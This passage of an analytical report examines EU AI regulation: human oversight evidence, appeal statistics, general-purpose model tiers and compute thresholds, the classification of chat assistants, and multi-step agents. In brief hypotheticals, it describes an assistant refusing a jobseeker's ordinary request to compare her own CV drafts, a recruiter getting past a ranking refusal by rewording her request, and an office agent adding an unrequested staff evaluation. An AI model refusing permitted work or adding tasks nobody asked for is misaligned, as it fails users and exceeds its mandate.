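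Parliament hasn't reached its own position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can't begin until Parliament agrees its position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). As of March, the committees planned to vote in February 2027 (Tar, *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws*, 2026). Until the institutions agree on a change, the current Article 22 applies, and the Court reads it as a ban.

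## Whether human review and appeals work in practice

The German schemes give a system a lower rating for dependence if a human checks its output or people can appeal. The lower rating is justified only if reviewers catch the system's mistakes and people harmed by a mistake appeal and win in time. Most of the evidence on human review is discouraging, with some important exceptions, and there is less evidence on appeals.

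### Polish officials who rarely overrode the software

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. A counsellor interviewed each person and ticked answers from fixed lists. The software added data already on file, calculated a score and proposed a profile. According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, 33% of people ended up in profile III, which in practice offered hardly any help.

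Counsellors had the final say over the profile, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed it in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had done so at least once. In a later tally, the share of changed profiles was still below 4%.

This oversight would have scored quite well on a checklist of formal powers, since a counsellor interviewed every claimant and could reject the result. But counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. Interviews in December 2014 lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, and 69% of those in 2015 took four minutes or less. Claimants could not appeal. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from them,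 and some never learned which profile they had.

Many studies attribute failures of oversight to people's tendency to trust computers too much. *How Context Matters*, which also examines the Polish system, adds factors related to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. If those factors matter, employing more counsellors or dropping the written justification might have helped more than teaching counsellors to be sceptical.

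The override rate also understates the counsellors' influence. The list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness, so a counsellor had to choose something else, such as "too much competition". Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. HIIG describes others who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, count such workarounds among the reasons officials who disliked the algorithm seldom corrected it openly. A workaround can help a claimant, but it can also harm her and leave no record for her to challenge.

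The scheme ended after a constitutional challenge, not because of counsellors' checks or individual complaints. In *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, the Polish Commissioner for Human Rights objected that the law allowed the use of personal data without adequate guarantees. In 2018, after job centres had used the profiles for about four years, the Tribunal ruled against the scheme because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified the data. The ruling didn't depend on whether the profiles were accurate. The government withdrew the software the next year.

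### Recruiters who were free to disagree

The Polish counsellors were short of time and knew that the ministry could check their changes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what professionals do without those pressures. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had already done a task, either adding up numbers or deciding how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

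About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from one that considered both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair system removed that preference but didn't reduce bias over nationality. The discriminatory system led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

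Participants often disagreed with the system. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the system. Reviewers can therefore disagree with a system often and still be influenced by its bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they represented their employer's perspective and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override the system.

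In a more recent experiment, described in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues simulated recommendations from language models and had 528 people screen CVs. Participants chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 kinds of job, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Those without AI, or with a neutral system, picked white and non-white candidates equally often. The trade publication HR Dive reports that participants' choices matched the bias of a moderately biased system and were only slightly less biased than the recommendations of a severely biased one. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, cites the finding that people chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

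The gap between 55% and 90% is probably due partly to differences in the candidates. In the American experiment, they were equally qualified, so participants had no strong reason to reject the recommendation. In the European one, applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, and participants had their own views about which of these mattered. Recruiters choosing between 40 similar CVs are closer to the American situation, so the CV tool's order could influence them a great deal even though they read all 40.

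### Doctors with wrong advice and with good advice

Job applicants rarely have an objectively correct rank, so it is hard to say when a recruiter was wrong to follow the tool. Mistaken reliance on a tool is easier to test with medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

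| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right or wrong |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced | Fell from 79.7% to 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | Fell from 81.3% to 24.8% |
| Very experienced | Fell from 82.3% to 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers created the suggestions themselves instead of using a working product, and set the error rate at 30%, so the figures don't predict how many mistakes a hospital would make. They do show that how well a reviewer performs with good advice is a poor guide to how well she will catch bad advice.

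Human reviewers can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with a language model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In this test, a rule that a doctor must always decide would have lost most of the model's advantage. But written cases leave out the examination and conversation, where a doctor might learn something the model doesn't know, so the result is weaker evidence against having doctors decide than it first appears.

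### What oversight policies assume

Laws often treat human involvement as a safeguard without requiring evidence that it works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The documents restricted decisions made solely by software, left the final decision to a human's discretion, or demanded "meaningful" oversight.

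Green compared these approaches with the research and found little support for any of them. Organizations can easily avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by giving a person a nominal role. Letting people override a system can also make outcomes worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The usual measures for making oversight meaningful have little more support. In some experiments, explanations led people to trust a system more even when it was wrong, and people still tended to defer to the system after training.

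Green also argues that promising human oversight makes a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt, and that when it fails, the blame falls on a junior official rather than the managers who bought it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, for example, the state's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, provided they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the software. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to consult a score that must not change the outcome. The European hiring experiment is another reason to doubt that such warnings are enough.

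Before an agency adopts a system, Green wants it to show that the system is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval. This is sensible for a benefits agency but less practical for a café filling one vacancy. The claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms at all is stronger than the evidence now supports. Green himself mentions one contrary finding, that child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors.

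### Where human judgement helped

The best evidence for the other side also comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial in a US county with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random share of families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years, and they were free to ignore it.

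Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose cases came with a score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Differences in harm by ethnicity, sex and income also seemed to shrink, but those estimates weren't statistically significant. The workers didn't simply investigate the cases with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that with the score, they no longer had to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

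The trial compared teams that had the software with teams that didn't, so it shows that software can improve human decisions. It doesn't directly show that humans improve the software's decisions, which is the assumption behind a lower rating for dependence. Testing the software alone was legally and practically impossible, so Grimon and Mills estimated that comparison from the data. They concluded that workers with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone.

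It probably helped that the teams had information the software lacked, such as the details of the current allegation. It probably also helped that they understood what went into the score, discussed cases together and had no rule encouraging them to follow it. A recruiter who rereads a CV has no extra information, since the tool has already processed the same document, but she might do better if she phoned the applicant.

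The reviewer's experience also matters. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models made less experienced doctors more accurate but didn't help specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. The way software presents its analysis can also help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested an algorithm that adapts which parts of a language model's analysis people see. When predicting income, participants who used it were more accurate than those who decided alone or saw the analysis in a simpler order.

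The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends training, explainable decisions, a clear interface, and reviewers with the right expertise and intentions. These are reasonable, but the experiments on explanations and training suggest that an employer could provide all of them and still miss most of the tool's mistakes, so it would also have to test whether its reviewers catch any.

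### Dutch parents who could appeal but kept losing

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents on childcare benefit as fraudsters or made them repay far too much. It often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. From 2013 it also used a learning system to select applications for manual checks. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the system used foreign nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials who checked the applications weren't told why they had been selected.

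The parents could file an objection with the authority and then go to court. But in 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families, including long delays in deciding their objections. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

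Objections and court appeals failed largely because officials and judges applied the same harsh rule as the original decision. Suppose a parent received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid €200 of her own contribution. If the rule said she must repay everything, even a careful reviewer would confirm the demand. An assessor using a checklist might still have rated dependence as fairly low, because there was an objection procedure, independent courts and a human check on selected files.

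Much of the harm also came before any final ruling, because parents had to find the money while they waited. Green sees such delays as a general weakness of rights to human intervention.

### Why a high reversal rate proves little

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, the median time they take to decide them and how many decisions they reverse. According to the European Commission, users challenged more than 100 million moderation decisions in roughly the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them.

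Many users got a post or an account back by appealing. But the 30% reversal rate doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong, or that the appeals system catches most mistakes, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Some appeal because their case is unusually strong, which would make the error rate among other decisions lower than 30%. Others with equally strong cases don't appeal because they missed the notice, don't write the language well or expect to lose.

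Suppose two platforms each remove 100,000 posts, receive 1,000 appeals and correctly reverse 300 of the removals, so both would publish a reversal rate of 30%. If 400 of the first platform's removals were mistakes and 10,000 of the second's were, appeals corrected 75% of the mistakes on the first platform and 3% on the second.

To tell them apart, someone has to review a random sample of the removals that nobody challenged. If reviewers find 40 mistakes in a sample of 400, the error rate among unchallenged removals is about 10%, give or take three percentage points. Reviewers shouldn't know what the software decided, since the hiring and mammogram experiments suggest they would lean towards its decision.

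A low reversal rate could mean either that the original decisions are good or that the reviewers confirm almost everything. Before October 2019, a low success rate for Dutch parents in court would have looked like evidence that the tax authority was usually right.

### Feeling fairly treated

A procedure can also make people feel fairly treated without correcting anything. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) studied perceptions of fairness with 267 people and an imagined loan application. The study varied whether applicants received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether applicants could contest it. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and the option to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either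 rating.

The experiment measured opinions about a process and didn't test whether a wrongly rejected borrower would get her loan. A bank could seem fairer to customers who never appeal just by adding an appeal button, even if it employed nobody to read the appeals. Explanations may also make a decision seem fairer to the person concerned, while making the official who reviews it more likely to trust a wrong recommendation.

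Perceived fairness matters for contestability because people who think an appeal is pointless are unlikely to make one. An assessment should treat it as one possible reason why few people appeal, not as evidence that the organisation corrects its mistakes.

### Scoring dependence by what happens

The Network's questions for German agencies already cover whether officials have enough time and whether people can use their remedies in practice. An assessor would need at least four measures to answer them with data.

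| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Wrong outputs that reviewers change, and right outputs that they spoil | Reviewers may influence the result through the data they enter |
| Time per case | Minutes spent on each case, including the shortest | A slow reviewer may still defer to the system |
| Appeal uptake | Share of wrongly treated people who appeal | Complaint statistics don't include those who stay silent |
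| Time to correction | Days until the person gets what she should have had | An average over successful appeals leaves out everyone still waiting |

The override rate is useful only if the assessor separates good overrides from bad ones. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and each changes 50, an override rate of 5%. The first office changes 45 wrong decisions and five right ones, which leaves ten mistakes. The second changes five wrong decisions and 45 right ones, which leaves 90 mistakes, 40 more than before the review. An organisation can test how well its reviewers tell right decisions from wrong ones by including cases with known answers. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance, which such tests would supply.

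Reviewers have limited time, and a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much of its work they need to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For 400 CVs, that would mean reading 157 with the first system and 118 with the second.

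For the CV tool, the assessor could ask experienced recruiters to read a random sample of the low-ranked CVs without seeing the scores. At three minutes each, 100 CVs would take five hours. Suppose the results suggest that the tool ranked 20 strong candidates too low. The employer finds two of them through its own random checks. Another six ask for a human review, and four of those get an interview before the employer fills the post. The employer has then corrected six of the 20 mistakes, leaving 70% uncorrected.

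A second employer might have the same written procedure but bury the notice in a privacy policy and answer requests only after it has hired someone. If its random checks also find two of the 20 mistakes and nobody else gets an interview in time, 90% of the mistakes remain. Both employers would get the same rating on a checklist, but their measured scores would be 0.7 and 0.9.

If dependence were measured as the share of mistakes that nobody corrects in time, an assessor could also multiply it by harm more sensibly than they could a rough score. A new system has no record yet, so the assessor could start from the worst case, as the Network recommends, and lower the rating only when the organisation can show that mistakes have been corrected.

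## General-purpose models and the systems built on them

A recruiter with 400 CVs can paste them into a general chat assistant and ask for the best 40, instead of using a specialised CV tool. Nobody designed the assistant for recruitment. Whether a system falls under the AI Act's list of high-risk uses depends on the purpose its provider describes, and a product described as useful for almost anything has no specific purpose to compare with the list. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) likewise found that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems can be harder to identify.

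Legislators responded with a second set of tiers, for models. A general-purpose AI model is the trained network, while a system is the product people use, which adds things like a chat window and standing instructions to the model. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, points out that one company can supply the model and another the system. Each may have duties of its own.

### How models got their own rules

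The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people could use for high-risk purposes. Providers would be exempt if they excluded all such uses in good faith. In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for general-purpose models regardless of how people used them, calling them "foundation models", a common name at the time.

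That autumn Spain, which was chairing the Council, made progress on a graduated scheme with stricter rules for more powerful models. Germany, France and Italy then resisted it, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed to pressure from their own AI companies. In a joint paper, the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Reuters, in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first.

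Germany, France and Italy argued mainly that the AI Act regulates applications of AI and that the risks come from those applications, not from the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. They also objected to a code that would bind only the largest providers, most of them American. The Decoder reports that they feared this would reduce trust in smaller European providers.

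Krafft and Zweig rejected a one-off certificate for algorithms on similar grounds. Their argument is sound for a wrongly ranked CV, because the harm depends on what the employer does with the ranking. But if a model has learned to mark down foreign names, every product built on it may have the same fault, and the companies building those products can't retrain the model. Some dangers also don't depend on any listed use. A model that helps somebody make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its provider sells it only as a study aid.

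The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, and the institutions reached a deal in December 2023. The three governments got the code of practice they wanted, but providers that ignore it still have legal duties and can be fined for breaching them.

### Article 51 and the compute threshold

The model tiers depend first on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the Commission's AI Office considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text.

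The higher tier is for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can enter it in two ways:

- It has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.
- The Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

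A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

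This test is useful because a provider can work out the figure before training is finished, when nobody can yet evaluate what the model can do. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk.

When designating a model, the Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The first four, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation, and the kinds of input and output. The other three are the model's capabilities (including its autonomy and the tools it can use), its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end users. The law presumes a large reach once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

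*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes only one of these seven criteria as connected to compute. This matches their wording, but the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens largely determines the amount of computation, so three of the criteria mostly measure size. Two more measure reach, and none measures what a person can do about a wrong output. For example, ten thousand business users count the same whether they are bakeries writing menus or lenders rejecting loan applicants.

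Commentators disagree about whether capability alone is enough to put a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk tier. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that a model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. That definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact must come from the model's reach or from harm to interests such as public health, security or fundamental rights, and the risk must be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) instead stresses that meeting any one of the conditions in Article 51 suffices. The first reading is narrower and fits the purpose of the tier better, since it would exclude a model whose exceptional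 ability is limited to something harmless, such as solving chess problems, though it would also give providers more grounds to dispute a classification.

### What providers of models have to do

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out the duties, which build up from one tier to the next.

| Model | Main duties |
|---|---|
| General-purpose | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content |
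| General-purpose with systemic risk | In addition, evaluation including adversarial testing, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, reporting of serious incidents, adequate cybersecurity |

Free open-source models in the lower tier are exempt from the requirements to keep documentation and to give information to other companies. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

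These obligations don't give a rejected job applicant an explanation or an appeal. At best, she benefits indirectly. The information that the model's provider passes to the company that built the hiring system might help an employer that has to explain a ranking. Adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail, might also find a bias before it affects her. But the provider's duty is to look for risks at the scale of the whole EU, which doesn't cover a misread CV.

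The 2025 Code of Practice gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. The European Commission presents it as comparable to official standards, but following it doesn't give providers the same legal presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models.

The code comes closest to the German axis of dependence in its treatment of irreversible harm. It lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, meaning lasting changes that would take extraordinary effort to undo or could not be undone, such as the spread of an engineered disease. Losing a job to another applicant is just as final, but the code does not cover that loss unless the same fault affects people on a very large scale. The code therefore uses reversibility to measure severity, as the Council of Europe's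 method does, rather than to measure whether anyone can get a decision corrected.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four roles within their own organisations: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. None of these roles involves handling complaints from the public. Providers must also give the people in the four roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

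That choice is reasonable for the dangers the drafters had in mind, such as an epidemic, which nobody can appeal against. But it means a model can move from the lower tier to the higher one without any change in what the people it affects can contest.

### Has the threshold held up?

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were developing at the time. Officials expected the set of models to change as the technology advanced. The leading companies' main models are now well above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the July 2026 amendment did not change it. A model that only just passes it today is no longer among the most advanced, so the presumption now covers models that don't fit the definition it was meant to approximate.

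*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and must do so when necessary to keep up with the technology, but it has no formula or timetable. The paper also notes that regulators rely on companies' self-reported compute figures.

Raising the threshold would solve only half of the problem, because models below it can also be dangerous. ESM3, a biology model, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that the Commission could still designate it, partly because of its unusual kinds of input and output.

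Developers can also build a very capable model without crossing the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a model that has already been trained, or let the finished model do much more computing each time it answers. That last kind of computing doesn't count toward the threshold. A model given an hour for each problem instead of a minute may solve far harder problems, but the amount of computing used to train it stays the same.

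The threshold is still useful because companies can easily check it and learn early whether they will probably have to deal with the Commission. It was never a good measure of danger, though, and it is getting worse. Moving it to 10²⁶ would spare the developers of some ordinary models needless work, but the Commission would then have to make much more active use of its power to designate smaller models.

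The exact amount of computation used to train the model hardly matters to the applicant. She has the same rights whether the model behind her rejection took 9 × 10²⁴ or 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

### Back to the list of uses

A system built on a general-purpose model also has to be classified by its use. If a software company builds a CV tool on somebody else's model and sells it to employers, the company is the provider of a high-risk system. It can fine-tune the model on old hiring decisions without becoming the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidance, it would normally become one only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training compute.

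A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chat assistant may, with a single request, make her employer responsible for documenting and testing a system it didn't build. Under Article 25, an employer that uses a tool for a new, high-risk purpose takes on a provider's duties, and the article explicitly covers general-purpose systems. The original provider normally has to help by supplying information, unless it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

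In paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission proposes a rule that would often produce a different result. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk from the start, particularly if such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Any exclusion would have to be clear, concrete and consistent in everything from the contract to the advertising.

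The two rules place the duties on different parties. If the assistant is already high-risk, the recruiter hasn't changed its purpose, so her employer is only a deployer and the provider has to do the documentation and testing. If the provider has properly excluded recruitment, those duties fall on the employer.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) concludes that paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines effectively creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and that providers may find it hard to rebut. It names ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot among the products the firm's clients ask about. Many providers advertise their assistants for human resources or legal research, so a disclaimer in the small print wouldn't help them.

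Whether a chatbot counts as high-risk can depend on how it responds to users as well as on what its provider writes. According to *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), the draft keeps a chatbot off the high-risk list if it declines to give voting advice or offers only neutral facts. A chatbot without such a safeguard can count as a voter advice tool. EPD welcomes this but complains that the point is buried in the examples and that its scope is unclear.

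A similar safeguard for recruitment would be to have the assistant refuse to rank applicants. A recruiter could get around this by asking for a comparison of 40 "professional profiles". The assistant might also refuse to help a jobseeker who wants to know which of three drafts of her own CV is the best.

### Who should carry the duties

BSA, the software companies' trade association, objects strongly to paragraph 12. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), it argued that this and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. BSA wants classification to take account of contracts and usage policies that restrict high-risk uses, and it asks for examples of sufficient restrictions. It also argues that because providers may be unable to control or see what their customers do, a business that chooses to use a general tool for a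 high-risk purpose should be responsible for the result.

BSA's objection to the wording is reasonable. In the draft, the Commission distinguishes an intended purpose from a reasonably foreseeable misuse, but two paragraphs later it uses foreseeability to help decide what the intended purpose is. The best response to BSA is that a use can hardly be misuse if the provider advertised the product for everything and never ruled that use out.

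The practical case for the rule is stronger than the textual one. Suppose 10,000 small businesses use the same assistant to choose between job applicants. Its provider can test once whether it marks down applicants with foreign names or career gaps. Otherwise, each business would have to run its own test without access to the training data, and a café owner hiring a Saturday worker won't do that. If BSA's position were adopted, many of these businesses would legally be providers of high-risk AI systems, and most wouldn't know it.

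But the provider can't test criteria it has never seen. A recruiter might ask the assistant to prefer "energetic" people who would "fit in with a young team", and the discrimination would come mostly from her. The provider also can't make her read the CVs at the bottom of the list or answer an applicant's email.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) separates four kinds of actor: those who provide the model, fine-tune it, integrate it into a product and deploy it. Duties would depend on principles such as who controls a risk, who can foresee it and who benefits. For the chat assistant, the provider would be responsible for general biases, and the employer for its own instructions and for giving applicants a way to object. This division is better than making whichever company the law calls the provider responsible for everything.

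The advocacy group CDT Europe wants the Commission's draft guidelines to specify when deployers take on a provider's responsibilities, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and it could still change paragraph 12 before it adopts the draft.

### One assistant in three uses

The same assistant falls into different classes of the German matrix depending on what people ask it to do. The classes below are estimates based on the matrix's criteria.

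| Use | Potential harm | Dependence | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Usually a spoilt dinner | Low: the cook can judge the recipe and find another | 0 |
| Benefits advice | Months of lost income | Medium: she can ask the benefits office, but may see no reason to | 1 or 2 |
| Ranking 400 CVs | A lost chance at a job | Medium to high: most applicants never get a human reading | 2 |

A recipe assistant is the easy case, but a wrong substitution could still badly hurt someone with a nut allergy. If the provider marketed the assistant specifically to people with allergies, an assessor would have to move it to the right on the matrix.

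The benefits case is hard because the assistant can cause harm without making a decision that anyone can appeal. Suppose it wrongly tells a woman that she earns too much for a housing benefit of €200 a month, so she doesn't apply. Eight months later a neighbour tells her that she qualifies, and by then she has lost €1,600 that she may not be able to claim back. If the benefits office had made the same mistake, it would have sent her a letter explaining how to object.

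Informal advice can therefore be harder to contest than an official refusal, even though the person is free to ignore it. The AI Act's list of uses doesn't deal with this well. It covers software that authorities use to decide who gets a benefit, but probably not a private question to a chat assistant. If the benefits office put the assistant on its own website, people would have more reason to trust it and would depend on it more, even if the model stayed the same.

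When ranking CVs, the assistant has all the weaknesses of the specialised tool, and the recruiter may keep no record of her instructions. An applicant who later asks how the employer ranked her might get no useful answer, because nobody can reconstruct those instructions. The employer could prevent this by saving the instructions and the ranking.

### Does a single tier mean anything?

Under paragraph 12 the whole assistant becomes high-risk, even when someone uses it for help making soup. The consequences are milder than the label. The provider would test and document the product once, not for each conversation. The duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system applies only when a deployer uses it for decisions about them, so the person making soup would not need to be notified.

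An average over all uses would be worse. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations in a month: 949,000 about recipes, 50,000 about benefits, and 1,000 that each rank 400 CVs. The rankings would barely affect the average because they make up only 0.1% of the conversations, but they affect up to 400,000 applicants. That is eight times as many people as the benefits conversations affect, if each of those is with a different person.

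The highest tier that any foreseeable use requires is a defensible basis for the duties a provider must meet before selling the assistant. But an assessor can learn almost nothing from that tier about how much people depend on the assistant, because the provider doesn't know whether a benefits office will also offer a telephone line or whether a recruiter will reread a CV on request. Each deployer would need its own rating for dependence, even if the assistant and its risk tier were identical everywhere.

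*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites Ebers, who considers the Act's risk categories inflexible and objects that providers largely certify themselves. The paper adds that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. *Beyond Training* cites Kontosis, who argues that rules for models leave largely unresolved who is responsible for harm once a system is in use.

Under a measurable standard, a provider could report a separate error rate for each of the three uses. It might find that the assistant gives unsafe recipes in one case in 50,000, gives wrong benefits advice in one in 20, and misses one strong applicant in ten. A benefits office would learn much more from those figures than from the label "high-risk". It would still have to decide what happens to the one claimant in 20 who gets wrong advice. For instance, it could have the assistant end every negative answer with a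 link to a human adviser.

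## AI agents that act over several steps

An AI agent acts through tools, for example by running code, filling in web forms or sending messages. It takes a step, processes the result and takes the next one until it finishes or somebody stops it. If a chat assistant wrongly tells a woman that she can't get housing benefit, she can still check before she gives up, but an agent handling her paperwork might withdraw an application she has already made. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that agents have more room to misread what a user wants because they work with less human oversight.

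### A purpose that arrives with the instruction

The provider of an office agent may know only that its product can read files, browse websites and send emails. One customer uses it to file expense receipts, and another to choose which tenants to evict. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that a provider has to assess the intended use before the system goes on the market, and so before either customer has given it any instructions.

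General agents are hard to classify mainly because the severity of possible harm depends on the task. Losing a receipt is far less serious than losing a home. An assessor who always assumes the worst would have to give nearly every general agent a high rating. Chat assistants raise the same problem, but an agent can also add subtasks that nobody requested. Suppose a café owner asks her agent to sort out the Saturday rota, and it compares how often each employee has called in sick and gives the best shifts to the most reliable. She may now be using AI to evaluate her staff without realising it, and that use is on the high-risk list.

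### Harm from a chain of small steps

Each step an agent takes can look like clerical work. At a housing office, an agent might open a family's application, copy their income, look up the limit, fill in a template and send the letter. If it enters their yearly income as monthly income, the family can be refused even though every later step is correct.

An agent that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can still make mistakes in many of its tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, it completes only about 67% of tasks without any mistake. Some mistakes won't matter and later steps may correct others, so the share of tasks with wrong outcomes could be much lower than a third.

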